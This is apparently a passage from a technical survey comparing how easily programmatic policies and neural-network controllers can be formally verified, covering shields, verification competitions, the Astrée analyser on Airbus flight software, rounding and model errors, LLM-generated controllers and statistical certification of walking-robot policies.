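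3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones. There were about 60,000 of them in Particle World, and looking through such a long list at every step would itself take too long.
4. During operation, the shield is active only when the current input lies in one of the merged regions.

Merging may add some safe inputs to the unsafe regions. The shield then runs more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

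In Particle World, the shield was now active 29 to 45 per cent of the time. This cut the time per run by 41 to 65 per cent compared with a shield that is always on, but the system was still 13 to 22 times slower than the unguarded network. Preparation took about one and a half to two and a half hours per network on a computing cluster, nearly all of it for the proofs in the second stage.

In the second task, a robot had to find its way through an unknown area. The full shield slowed the system by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8, and the selective shield by 1.5 to 3.6. For three of the five networks, the selective shield was active less than 4 per cent of the time. To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs in this task and relied on the sampling algorithm alone. The robot therefore runs without a shield in regions that are only probably safe, so the guarantee for the whole system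 is also probabilistic.

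## Whether programs are easier to verify than neural networks

A shield makes it unnecessary to prove anything about the neural network it guards. Developers avoid such proofs because they expect networks to be far harder to verify than programs, which is also the main argument for programmatic policies. That expectation is correct for most questions about single decisions and for some proofs over unlimited time. For runs of a fixed length, there is much less evidence that programs are easier to verify, and some of the largest proofs are about networks.

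### Where a short program helps

A program with one if-statement has two paths. Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive ("on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). Each ReLU therefore acts as an if-statement, and 64 of them allow 2⁶⁴ combinations of on and off, or about 10¹⁹. As with tree ensembles, most of these combinations are impossible, but a verifier has to rule them out.

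Some questions about a decision tree can also be answered without search. All the states in which it chooses a dangerous action can be listed by collecting the leaves with that action, each of which is a box of states. No efficient exact method is known for doing this with a neural network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that computing the exact list took 6,352 seconds for VCAS, a small collision-avoidance task for aircraft. Approximate methods covered about 90% of the dangerous region in 0.3 to 13 seconds.

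Programs are also easier to verify when the policy has memory. The racing program of Verma and colleagues stores four earlier engine speeds, which a verifier can treat as ordinary state variables. A recurrent network stores its memory in a list of numbers with no stated meaning. Marzari and colleagues point out that a verifier can't easily determine which of these internal states can occur, so it may raise false alarms based on impossible histories.

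The maturity of SMT solvers is a weaker argument that programs are easier to verify, because the solvers that handle decision trees can also handle ReLU networks, which contain only linear arithmetic and if-statements. The program's advantage is that its formula is usually shorter. Networks with other kinds of neurons, such as sigmoids, contain exponentials, which linear arithmetic can't express.

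### Jumps at a threshold

In the small system with the deviation x, the tree's correction jumps at 0, so a verifier has to cut the set there. The following network with two ReLUs controls the same machine without a jump:

```
u = 0.3 - relu(x + 0.3) + relu(x - 0.3)
```

Between −0.3 and 0.3 this gives u = −x, and outside that range it gives the same corrections as the tree, 0.3 and −0.3. A set of starting values from −0.1 to 0.2 stays in one piece, shrinking to the range from −0.05 to 0.1 after one step and halving again at each later step. Under the tree, the pieces soon spread over nearly the whole range from −0.3 to 0.3.

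However, the formula u = −x is also a short program, and a tree with formulas at its leaves has no jumps if neighbouring formulas agree at the threshold. A network that picks one of a few fixed actions jumps just as a tree with fixed actions does. The relevant difference is therefore between policies with jumps and policies without them. Programs still tend to be harder to verify in this respect, because many of the trees that researchers have tried to verify choose among fixed actions, while networks for continuous control usually return a smoothly varying force.

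A program can also be so large that it is no easier to verify than a network. A tree that closely imitates a network on a hard task may need thousands of nodes. The tree for the simulated runner, for example, has 9,757.

### The same policy as a network and as a tree

Most comparisons between programs and networks involve two policies that behave differently, so it is hard to tell whether one was easier to verify because of its form or its behaviour. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* by converting ReLU networks into decision trees that choose the same action in every state.

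The conversion starts with the whole input space as one region and applies three rules:

1. If some neuron is on for part of the region and off for the rest, split the region where the neuron switches.
2. If every neuron is fixed, the score of each action is a linear formula. If different actions can still win, split the region where two of their scores are equal.
3. If only one action can win, turn the region into a leaf with that action.

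In one of their examples, the network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and three actions. The neuron computes relu(x₁), and the scores of the actions are 0.001, 0 and relu(x₁). The first rule splits at x₁ = 0 and the second at x₁ = 0.001:

```
if x1 <= 0
    then action 1
    else if x1 <= 0.001
        then action 1
        else action 3
```

In general, each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, so the boundaries can be slanted. The paper calls the result a soft decision tree. That name usually refers to trees in which each test gives a probability of going left or right, but here the input always follows the more likely branch, so the tree behaves like an ordinary decision tree.

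The algorithm solves a linear program before each split to check that both sides contain some input, and it never creates branches that no input can reach. The number of nodes therefore grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, as long as the numbers of inputs, layers and actions stay fixed. The degree of that polynomial is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers, which is a serious restriction. From the counting argument in the proof, one can work out how many regions the neurons may create before the final splits between actions:

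| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | two of 32 neurons | 280,000 |
| 4 | two of 32 neurons | 1.7 billion |
| 12 | three of 64 neurons | about 10³⁸ |

In practice, the trees can be much smaller than these limits. Chang and colleagues converted each of their networks to a tree in under a minute, but the networks had only two inputs (Mountain Car) or four (cart-pole), and the cart-pole trees grew faster with network size than the Mountain Car trees.

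They then verified both forms of each policy in two ways. The first encoded the whole run as a single formula, as in bounded model checking. The second, a recursive analysis, computed the reachable set for one or two steps, enclosed it in a box and started again from the box. In Mountain Car, the car started at rest from a position between −0.11 and −0.10 and had to reach the top. In cart-pole, the pole had to be within 12 degrees of upright at the end.

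The single-formula test for Mountain Car used the network with only one hidden neuron and a time limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). Verification hit the limit beyond 38 steps for the network and beyond 64 for the three-leaf tree. For cart-pole, no policy, whether network or tree, could be verified beyond 10 steps within the limit. The recursive analysis covered 200 steps of Mountain Car and 25 of cart-pole. With this method, verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network for Mountain Car and up to twice as fast for cart-pole, and the advantage grew with the number of layers in the network.

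Both forms make identical decisions, so the speed-up must come from how the policy is written. The conversion probably helps because it works out once which combinations of neurons are possible. The network's formula leaves this to the solver at every time step and also contains an extra unknown for each neuron.

This is good evidence that the form of a policy matters, but the effect is modest. A factor of two doesn't make long cart-pole runs feasible, and rewriting the policy did little to curb the growth with the number of steps. Chang and colleagues used their own general-purpose solver for both forms and left a fuller comparison with the leading verifiers to future work, so a specialised network verifier might do better on the original network. And because the network and its tree jump at the same states, the experiment can't show how much a smooth policy would have helped.

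Still, the method lets the developer verify the tree and run the network, because a proof about the tree also applies to the network. This isn't possible with programs that only imitate a network.

### Single decisions: networks have caught up in practice

Reluplex, the network verifier that performed worse than the tree checks in 2018, used an exact search over combinations of neuron states. The strongest verifiers now compute bounds first and search only where the bounds are too loose.

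For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 0.6 in the small network above, and the verifier is computing an upper limit on the next deviation, x′ = 1.5x + u. The first neuron is always on, so the correction simplifies to u = −x + relu(x − 0.3). The second neuron may be on or off.

- With plain intervals, the verifier bounds each term of the original formula separately. It finds that u can be as high as 0.3 and x′ as high as 1.2, which exceeds the safety limit of 1.
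- With linear bounds, the verifier replaces relu(x − 0.3) with a straight line that lies on or above it throughout the range, in this case 0.5x. Then u is at most −0.5x, and x′ is at most x, so it can't exceed 0.6.

The second calculation tracks how u depends on x. A similar lower bound shows that x′ is never negative, and the same argument works for negative deviations. The range from −0.6 to 0.6 is therefore an inductive invariant, and the network is safe for all time. If the bounds had been too loose, the verifier could have used branch and bound, which here would split the problem into one case with the second neuron on and one with it off.

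*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), indicates how far such tools have come. The competition tests networks in isolation. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a requirement on the outputs and a time limit. There were 25 sets of problems, and the time limits within a set total at most six hours. Eight teams entered, and one withdrew. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It handles convolutional networks, which process images, and transformers, the architecture behind language models.

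The problem sets range from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Tools of the Reluplex generation could not have attempted a network as large as VGG-16, although a tool that enters a set doesn't necessarily solve every problem in it.

In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. A false claim of safety can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation. By contrast, a simple independent program can recheck every leaf of a small decision tree.

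Marzari and colleagues describe single-decision verification as the most mature part of the field. When they compared tools on control policies, including ones for cart-pole and a lunar lander, bound-based tools consistently beat exact solvers as the number of questions grew. In the planning tasks where tree ensembles were much faster to verify than networks, the network verifier was Marabou, an exact solver descended from Reluplex. A newer tool might therefore narrow the gap, although nobody seems to have tried one on those tasks.

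Single decision trees are still easier to verify in theory, because checking one decision of a ReLU network is NP-complete, but in practice this kind of check is no longer very difficult for a network with a few hundred neurons and a handful of inputs.

### Whole runs: the environment sets the limits

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools for physical systems, has a category for neural networks in closed loop. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks with 2 to 12 state variables and time spans between 0.4 and 40 seconds. CORA, one of the four tools that took part, first simulates random runs to look for failures. If it finds none, it propagates polynomial zonotopes, which are sets with curved sides, through the network and the equations of motion. The table shows some of CORA's results. The number of decisions is the time span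 divided by the time between two readings.

| Task | State dimension | Hidden layers | Decisions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | five of 20 | 50 | proved | 3 s |
| Unicycle car | 4 | one of 500 | 50 | proved | 8 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | three of 64 | 30 | proved | 5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | three of 64 | 50 | proved | 33 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | two of 64 | 30 | proved | 412 s |
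| Navigation, robust training | 4 | two of 64 | 30 | proved | 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | two of 256 | 40 | unknown | 95 s |

The quadrotor is the most informative case. Schilling and colleagues verified a tree controlling a quadrotor with six state variables over 30 control periods, from starting states that varied by 0.05 in two variables. The network here controls a model with 12 variables over 50 periods, from starting states that vary by 0.4 in six of them. The tasks, tools and computers differ, so this doesn't prove that networks are easier to verify, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that verifying them is out of reach.

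CORA also verified a cart-pole network over 500 decisions. From the eighth to the tenth second, the network keeps the cart's position and the pole's angle and rate of turn within 0.001 of zero. The proof covers only starting states whose distance from the centre, in each variable, is at most 40% of what was intended. König and colleagues never obtained a proof for 200 steps with the trees they trained, but those trees can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Such a policy keeps overshooting, so its reachable set repeatedly crosses thresholds. The ARCH-COMP network can set any acceleration within limits and lets the motion die down.

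The two navigation networks have the same size and the same task, driving a robot around an obstacle. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. The second took about 1/180 as long to verify as the first, a much bigger difference than Chang and colleagues obtained by turning a network into a tree. This is a single pair of networks, but it suggests that how a developer trains a policy can matter more than the language it is written in.

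In spacecraft docking, the simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosures grew until they were useless. The start region is 36 units wide in both position variables, which probably made it hard to enclose the network's behaviour tightly. Nonlinear physics can't explain the growth, because the equations of motion are linear.

CORA settled 21 of its 23 test cases, 14 with a proof and 7 by finding a real failure. Still, most of these runs are short and many start regions are small. Proofs for decision trees have the same restrictions, because a verifier must push sets of states through the equations of motion whatever the policy. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the dominant bottleneck for whole runs. In their overview of tools, which omits the four from ARCH-COMP, only three entries cover more than one step, and two of these give only probabilistic guarantees. They also regret the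 lack of standard test problems for whole runs, although ARCH-COMP has provided some for years.

Programs have a clearer advantage when the proof has to cover unlimited time. A linear policy fits directly into sum-of-squares optimisation, which let Zhu and colleagues verify a line of eight cars with 16 state variables. None of the ARCH-COMP tasks requires an unlimited-time proof or has that many variables. A ReLU network is not a polynomial, so researchers often train a second network as the barrier or Lyapunov function and then verify that the two networks together meet the conditions. Marzari and colleagues note that this shifts the burden of verification instead of removing it. The tools for that step are improving, however, and the α,β-CROWN team reports that a new technique cut the time for checking such Lyapunov networks by more than half.

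### The price in performance

A developer gains little from a program that is easier to verify but controls the system badly. The loss in performance from using a program instead of a neural network varies greatly from task to task.

On cart-pole, the directly trained SYMPOL trees came close to the maximum score. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) presents Broccoli, an algorithm that searches systematically for the best small tree. It tries trees in order of size and skips those that would produce a run it has already seen. It needs only a simulator, without equations or a network to imitate. Among trees at most three tests deep, it found some that balanced the pole for 10,000 steps in simulation. Those results hold only for the starts it simulated, so a tree found this way still needs a proof.

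Gradient-boosted trees and random forests also nearly matched the networks they imitated in most of the planning tasks. These results don't show how well an ensemble trained by reinforcement learning from the start would perform.

Programs underperform neural networks by a wider margin when a task rewards fine control. Verma and colleagues' racing program took up to 45% longer per lap than its network, and Zhu and colleagues' verified cart-pole program took nearly three times as many steps to settle as the shielded network.

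A larger program can make up much of the difference, as the unverified tree for the simulated runner did. On a task like this, a small program may be easy to verify and a large one can perform well, but nobody has yet shown how to get both in one program.

Searching harder for small trees is unlikely to solve this. With |P| possible tests, |A| actions and n tests in the tree, there are about

> |P|ⁿ · |A|ⁿ⁺¹

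trees of a given shape. For cart-pole, with 20 thresholds for each of four variables, two actions and seven tests, this comes to about 5 × 10¹⁵. Going from four variables to twelve multiplies the number by 3⁷, or 2,187. Broccoli examined only about 46 million trees at this setting because it could skip the rest or stop early, but Demirović and colleagues acknowledge that large trees and high-dimensional environments may be out of reach. They add that some environments may have no good small tree at all.

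The kind of input also matters. The Atari Pong tree takes seven numbers as input instead of the screen. Threshold tests on single pixels would recognise a ball poorly. For robots that rely on cameras, a program therefore usually needs another component, often a neural network, to turn the image into a few variables.

Manganaris and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern in which methods that make good use of more data and computing power tend to outperform methods that build in human knowledge. They also see that the complexity that makes large networks capable makes them hard to trust. A hand-written sketch or a limit on tree size builds in human knowledge. Such restrictions reduce performance only slightly on cart-pole, but they are likely to reduce it most on the complex tasks for which developers turned to neural networks.

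## From the verified model to the running system

The proofs in the earlier sections assume that the policy computes exactly, reads the true state, and acts on an environment with known equations. On a real machine, the policy is compiled code that works with rounded numbers, its inputs come from imperfect sensors, and the equations are only approximately right. Anyone who deploys the controller needs to know how large these errors can be before the proof no longer holds.

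### Rounding can break an invariant

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits. The number 0.3 has no finite binary expansion, and the closest value in the usual 64-bit format is too small by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷. This error breaks the largest invariant of the small system, the interval from −0.6 to 0.6. In exact arithmetic, a deviation of 0.6 stays at 0.6. When the correction of 0.3 is stored as this smaller value, the deviation moves slightly past 0.6, the excess grows by at least half at every step, and the machine leaves the safe set at step 93.

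A slightly smaller invariant solves the problem. The interval from −0.59 to 0.59 remains invariant as long as the correction is at least 0.295, which leaves a margin of 0.005, far more than the rounding error.

Rounding causes larger errors when a program subtracts two large numbers that are nearly equal. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project page of a tool for checking control software, gives an example with x = 1,125,899,973,951,488. The program computes x + 1 and x − 1, stores both in 32-bit format and subtracts them. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. Near x, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 134,217,728 apart, and x lies exactly halfway between two of them, so x + 1 rounds up and x − 1 rounds down.

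Verified programs can contain large numbers too. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum program chooses its branch by testing polynomials with coefficients as large as 115,496. Rounding a number of that size to 32-bit floating point can change it by almost 0.004, so the program may choose the wrong branch close to a boundary. A verifier can allow for this by proving the condition with a margin larger than the total rounding error.

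### Analysing the source code

Abstract interpretation proves properties of the source code itself, including its rounding. The analyser runs the program on sets of values instead of single values, much as reachability analysis does with states. Loops need special care because a control program repeats the same cycle for hours. Take this one, in which y starts at 0:

```
repeat forever:
    read input           (between -1 and 1)
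    y = 0.9*y + input
```

After one cycle y lies between −1 and 1, after two between −1.9 and 1.9, and the range keeps growing towards ±10 without ever reaching it. The analyser therefore jumps to a larger range, say from −100 to 100, a step called widening, and checks whether one more cycle stays inside it. Since 0.9 × 100 + 1 = 91, it does, so the range is an inductive invariant.

Astrée, an analyser for C programs, applies the method to flight-control software. It looks for run-time errors, such as division by zero, access beyond the end of an array or a number too large for its format. The Ariane 5 rocket had to be destroyed on its maiden flight because of one such error, an arithmetic overflow (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019).

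Development of Astrée began in November 2001. Two years later, according to École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control program of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC. Astrée then analyzed the A380's flight-control program, which Cousot (2007), one of the tool's developers, put at a million lines. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society, that analysis took 14 hours and raised no false alarms.

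### Getting rid of false alarms

In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe how they reached zero false alarms at Airbus on a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. The first analysis produced 467 alarms, and each analysis took about six hours.

They had to investigate every alarm, because a real error can hide others. If X might be zero, the analyser raises an alarm for "Y = 1/X" but not for a later "Z = 1/X". It assumes that the program stops at the first division if X is zero, so it treats X as nonzero at the second.

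Many alarms came from a single widely used function for which the analyser widened its ranges too often. The tool's developers added an option to widen less often, and 327 alarms remained. Most of these came from a function that interpolates between table entries. The analyser had mixed up different table positions and so couldn't rule out a division by zero. Delmas and Souyris told it to treat each position separately, which left 11 alarms. At least one of them was real. In simplified notation:

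```
if PM1 < 25 or PM2 < 25
    then result = 9216
    else result = 460800/(PM1 + PM2)
```

The program can divide by zero even though it first tests that both numbers are at least 25. PM1 and PM2 are hardware inputs, and the program reads them once for the test and again for the division, so both could drop to zero in between. A proof about the policy as a mathematical function would not reveal this error, because a function receives each input only once per decision. Delmas and Souyris report that they eventually reached zero alarms, but don't explain how they dealt with this alarm.

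### Digital filters

Flight-control programs smooth their sensor readings with digital filters, which were a major source of false alarms in early versions of Astrée. The example on the project page computes each output as

> new output = 1.5 × (last output) − 0.7 × (output before that) + a weighted sum of recent inputs.

If the analyser records only that the last two outputs lie between −M and M, its range for the next output must extend to 1.5M + 0.7M = 2.2M. The range more than doubles in every cycle, so the analyser soon reports an overflow, even though the real filter is stable and its large outputs die down when the input does.

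To prove this, the analyser has to track the last two outputs together. Call them a and b, with a the more recent, and define

> Q = a² − 1.5ab + 0.7b².

Without new input, the next pair is 1.5a − 0.7b and a. Substituting these into the formula shows that Q shrinks to exactly 0.7 times its old value in every cycle. Bounded inputs can raise Q only by a limited amount. For a large enough K, the ellipse of states with Q ≤ K is therefore an inductive invariant. Q plays the same role as a Lyapunov function, and the analyser can take Q's coefficients directly from the filter's code.

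For this example, Astrée proves that the output stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05. The bound is loose, since the input rises towards 350 and the output settles there too, but an overflow would require a number above 3.4 × 10³⁸. Souyris and Delmas report in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that ellipses removed all the false alarms caused by imprecise bounds on filters. They add that the analysis accounts for every possible rounding error, even though Astrée itself uses floating-point arithmetic.

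### Large programs, modest properties

Astrée handles programs with more than 10,000 variables, whereas the closed-loop proofs for decision trees described earlier involved at most six. One reason is that even very loose bounds can rule out an overflow, while a proof that a drone stays in its corridor may fail if the bounds are off by a few centimetres.

The other reason is that the analysis needs no model of the aircraft. The user specifies a range for each sensor input, and the analyser assumes the input can take any value in that range at every cycle, so the proof doesn't depend on how the plane responds to the program's commands. The racing program's output bounds were of the same kind. Delmas and Souyris replaced even the sine function with one that may return anything between −1 and 1. They also set a limit of 3.6 million cycles, or ten hours of flight at one cycle every 10 milliseconds.

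A proof that the code has no run-time errors establishes very little about control. If a programmer swaps the two corrections in the small system, the policy pushes the deviation further from zero. The code still has no run-time errors, but a deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.45, 0.975 and then 1.76, leaving the safe set at the third step. Safe flight requires proofs from both source-code analysis and closed-loop verification, and the success of the first on a million lines is no evidence that the second could handle a program of that size.

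### Controllers written by language models

Since 2025, several research groups have combined language models with formal tools to produce controllers. A language model's mistakes don't affect the soundness of a proof if a separate program checks every step. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose certificates and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean to verify them.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to search for proofs and help compute control envelopes. It covers five case studies. Its proofs are about sets of permitted actions, not a finished controller. They hold for unlimited time and don't approximate the model.

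In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025), several language-model agents turn a verbal description into an optimisation problem and pass it to an established solver. The certificate concerns stability and robustness. An H-infinity bound limits how strongly a controller lets disturbances affect the output, usually in this form:

> total energy of the output ≤ γ² × total energy of the disturbance.

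This is a useful guarantee for a controller, but it doesn't show that the system stays out of a given set of bad states.

None of these checks can establish whether the requirement written by the language model matches what the user wanted. Suppose the user of the small system asks for a deviation of no more than 1 in either direction, and the language model writes only "x ≤ 1". A policy that always applies a correction of −0.3 meets this requirement forever from every allowed start, and a solver can prove it. But under this policy, a deviation of 0.2 moves to 0, −0.3, −0.75 and then −1.425, and the last value is outside the range the user wanted.

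Such mistakes do occur. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) tested 60 differently worded instructions for steering around obstacles. When a language model solved the problem directly, its paths hit obstacles. When it wrote code for a formal synthesis method instead, the results improved, but many incorrect programs still ran. In one case, the code misdescribed the obstacles, so the method solved the wrong problem. A second agent that checked the code before it ran could block such programs.

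Other projects rely on tests instead of proofs. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) has a language model write a robot controller, runs it through a test suite and uses the failures to revise the code.

### Adding disturbances and model errors to the proof

The usual way to allow for an imperfect model is to add an unknown quantity to the equations and prove safety for every value it can take. In the small system, let w be a disturbance of at most d in either direction:

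```
x' = 1.5*x + u + w,    with  -d <= w <= d
```

An interval from −c to c is an invariant if it passes two worst-case checks. The deviation can move from the edge to 1.5c − 0.3 + d, which must not exceed c, so c can be at most 0.6 − 2d. It can also move from 0 to 0.3 + d, so c must be at least that large. Both conditions can hold only if d is at most 0.1, and at that limit the only symmetric interval that works runs from −0.4 to 0.4. No proof exists for larger disturbances, because the system is unsafe. With d = 0.11, for example, the deviation can go from 0 to 0.41, and a steady disturbance then keeps driving it outward.

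The proof can account for errors in the equations in the same way. Suppose the deviation grows by a factor between 1.4 and 1.6 instead of exactly 1.5. For deviations up to 0.6, the model is then wrong by at most 0.06 per step. Setting d = 0.06 gives an invariant from −0.48 to 0.48. A verifier that uses the range of growth factors directly gives a slightly larger invariant, from −0.5 to 0.5, because it accounts for the error being smaller near zero.

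When a model simplifies the physics, the resulting error can be bounded mathematically. For example, the linear cart-pole model used by Bastani and colleagues replaces the sine of an angle θ with θ itself, which causes an error of at most θ³/6. For angles up to 0.2 radians, the error is at most about 0.0013. A verifier can treat this error and the other neglected terms as disturbances.

A bound on the error is harder to find when the model was learned from data, because the error is known only at the measured states. Suppose an engineer tests the small machine with both corrections at 121 deviations, spaced 0.01 apart from −0.6 to 0.6, and finds that the learned model is wrong by at most 0.02 at these points. If the error can change by at most 0.5 per unit of deviation, it can be at most 0.0025 larger between them. That gives d = 0.0225, and the proof succeeds.

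But the limit on how fast the error can change has to come from knowledge of the machine, since no finite number of measurements can prove it. The number of measurements also grows very quickly with the number of state variables. With six variables and the same spacing, the engineer would need about three trillion measurements for each action.

This is why methods that learn the model usually offer weaker guarantees. Anderson's alternative to REVEL learns a model during training and ensures safety only with high probability. For systems that can be run but not described by equations, Wang and colleagues recommend using reinforcement learning to find the certificate. However, a verifier cannot check the result without a model or an error bound.

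### Sensors and cameras

A policy acts on measurements, which can differ from the true state. In the small system, an error matters only if it makes the tree choose the wrong branch. If the measurement can be off by m, this can happen for deviations between −m and m. In the worst case, the deviation is m and the correction raises it to 1.5m + 0.3. The invariant from −0.6 to 0.6 still holds if this value is at most 0.6, so the proof still works for measurement errors of up to 0.2. Verse handles sensor errors similarly.

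When a controller uses a camera, its inputs are no longer the state variables in the proof. Even a 100 by 100 greyscale image gives it 10,000 inputs. The set of all images that show an obstacle two metres ahead has no simple description, because the pixels also depend on the light, the background and the dirt on the lens. A full proof would need a model of how each state of the world produces an image.

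If a neural network instead estimates the obstacle's position for a verified program, the proof holds only if the network's error stays within a limit, which developers can usually check only by testing. According to Manganaris and colleagues, a known weakness of neural networks is poor performance in situations unlike their training data, so a limit measured in sunshine may not hold in fog.

Even a low error rate makes errors likely over many estimates. At ten images per second, the system makes 600 estimates a minute. If 99.9% of estimates are within the limit and errors are independent, the chance that all 600 are within it is only 55%. Real errors tend to come in groups, for instance while the sun is low. At the same error rate, this means fewer minutes contain an error, but the system can make several wrong decisions in a row.

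### How many successful runs are enough

When there are no usable equations, statistical model checking offers a weaker guarantee. The tester draws random starts and disturbances, runs the controller and counts failures. Suppose that each run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is greater than some limit ε, this chance is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. To make it no larger than δ, the tester needs

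> n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 0.001, the result is 6,904.3, so 6,905 runs without a failure are enough. A policy whose failure probability is above 1 in 1,000 then has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all of them.

The formula does not depend on the state dimension or the size of the policy, so it works for any system that can be run often enough. A decision tree has no advantage over a neural network here.

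The calculation covers a single test of a finished policy. If a developer tests one policy after another until one passes, the probability of accepting a bad one can grow with the number of tests. With ten policies and δ = 0.01 for each test, it can approach 10%. Dividing δ by the number of planned tests solves this and increases n only slightly, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

### A statistical certificate for a walking robot

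*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) makes such a test part of training. Its algorithm first optimises a neural network on a small set of scenarios, each of which fixes the start and all later disturbances. It then tests the network on random scenarios. If the network breaks a safety rule or earns less than a target reward, the algorithm adds the failed scenarios to the set and trains again. It improves the network by trying small random changes, as VEL does with its programs.

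With ε and δ both set to 1%, the formula requires 459 successful runs. Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 for each certified policy. At 1,000 runs, a policy that fails more than 1% of the time has a 0.004% chance of passing, so it would take more than 200 tests for the total risk to reach 1%.

In the main tasks, simulated bodies must move forward quickly without falling. The table shows the certified minimum reward, with and without noise of about 1% in the sensors and motors. The comparison column gives the best average reward among the other learning methods in the paper, none of which provides a certificate.

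| Task | Certified minimum | Certified minimum, with noise | Best average elsewhere | Computing time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 | 10,911 h |
| Ant (four legs) | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 | 5,754 h |
| Walker (two legs) | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 | 3,205 h |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 | 2,891 h |

For the version without noise, training took an estimated 7 to 17 hours on up to 1,000 cores, while the other methods took an estimated 4 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

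The new algorithm also produced a certified policy for each of six further tasks that reward speed but impose a speed limit. Eight established methods for safe learning, which were designed only to keep violations rare, exceeded the limits in 46 of 48 combinations of method and task. Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 publicly available policies for the four walking tasks, checking only whether they avoided unsafe states, and 19 failed.

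None of the closed-loop proofs described in the earlier sections handles a system nearly as complex as a simulated humanoid. But Curcio and colleagues call their policies "formally verified" and say that the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. Their certificate is weaker than that, since it would allow a fall in one run out of 100. It also applies only to the simulator and to the distribution from which the scenarios came. They leave tests on physical robots to future work.

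Statistical testing can easily miss rare failures. The cart-pole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts would almost certainly pass a test of 6,905 runs, and it should, because its failure rate is far below 1 in 1,000. A tester would need about 58 million runs to have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one failure.

This is feasible in a fast simulator. Tests on a physical cart-pole would avoid the model error, but each 200-step run takes four seconds. The 459 runs for a 1% certificate would take about half an hour, and 6,905 runs would take almost eight hours. The 58 million runs would take more than seven years, not counting the time to reset the cart.
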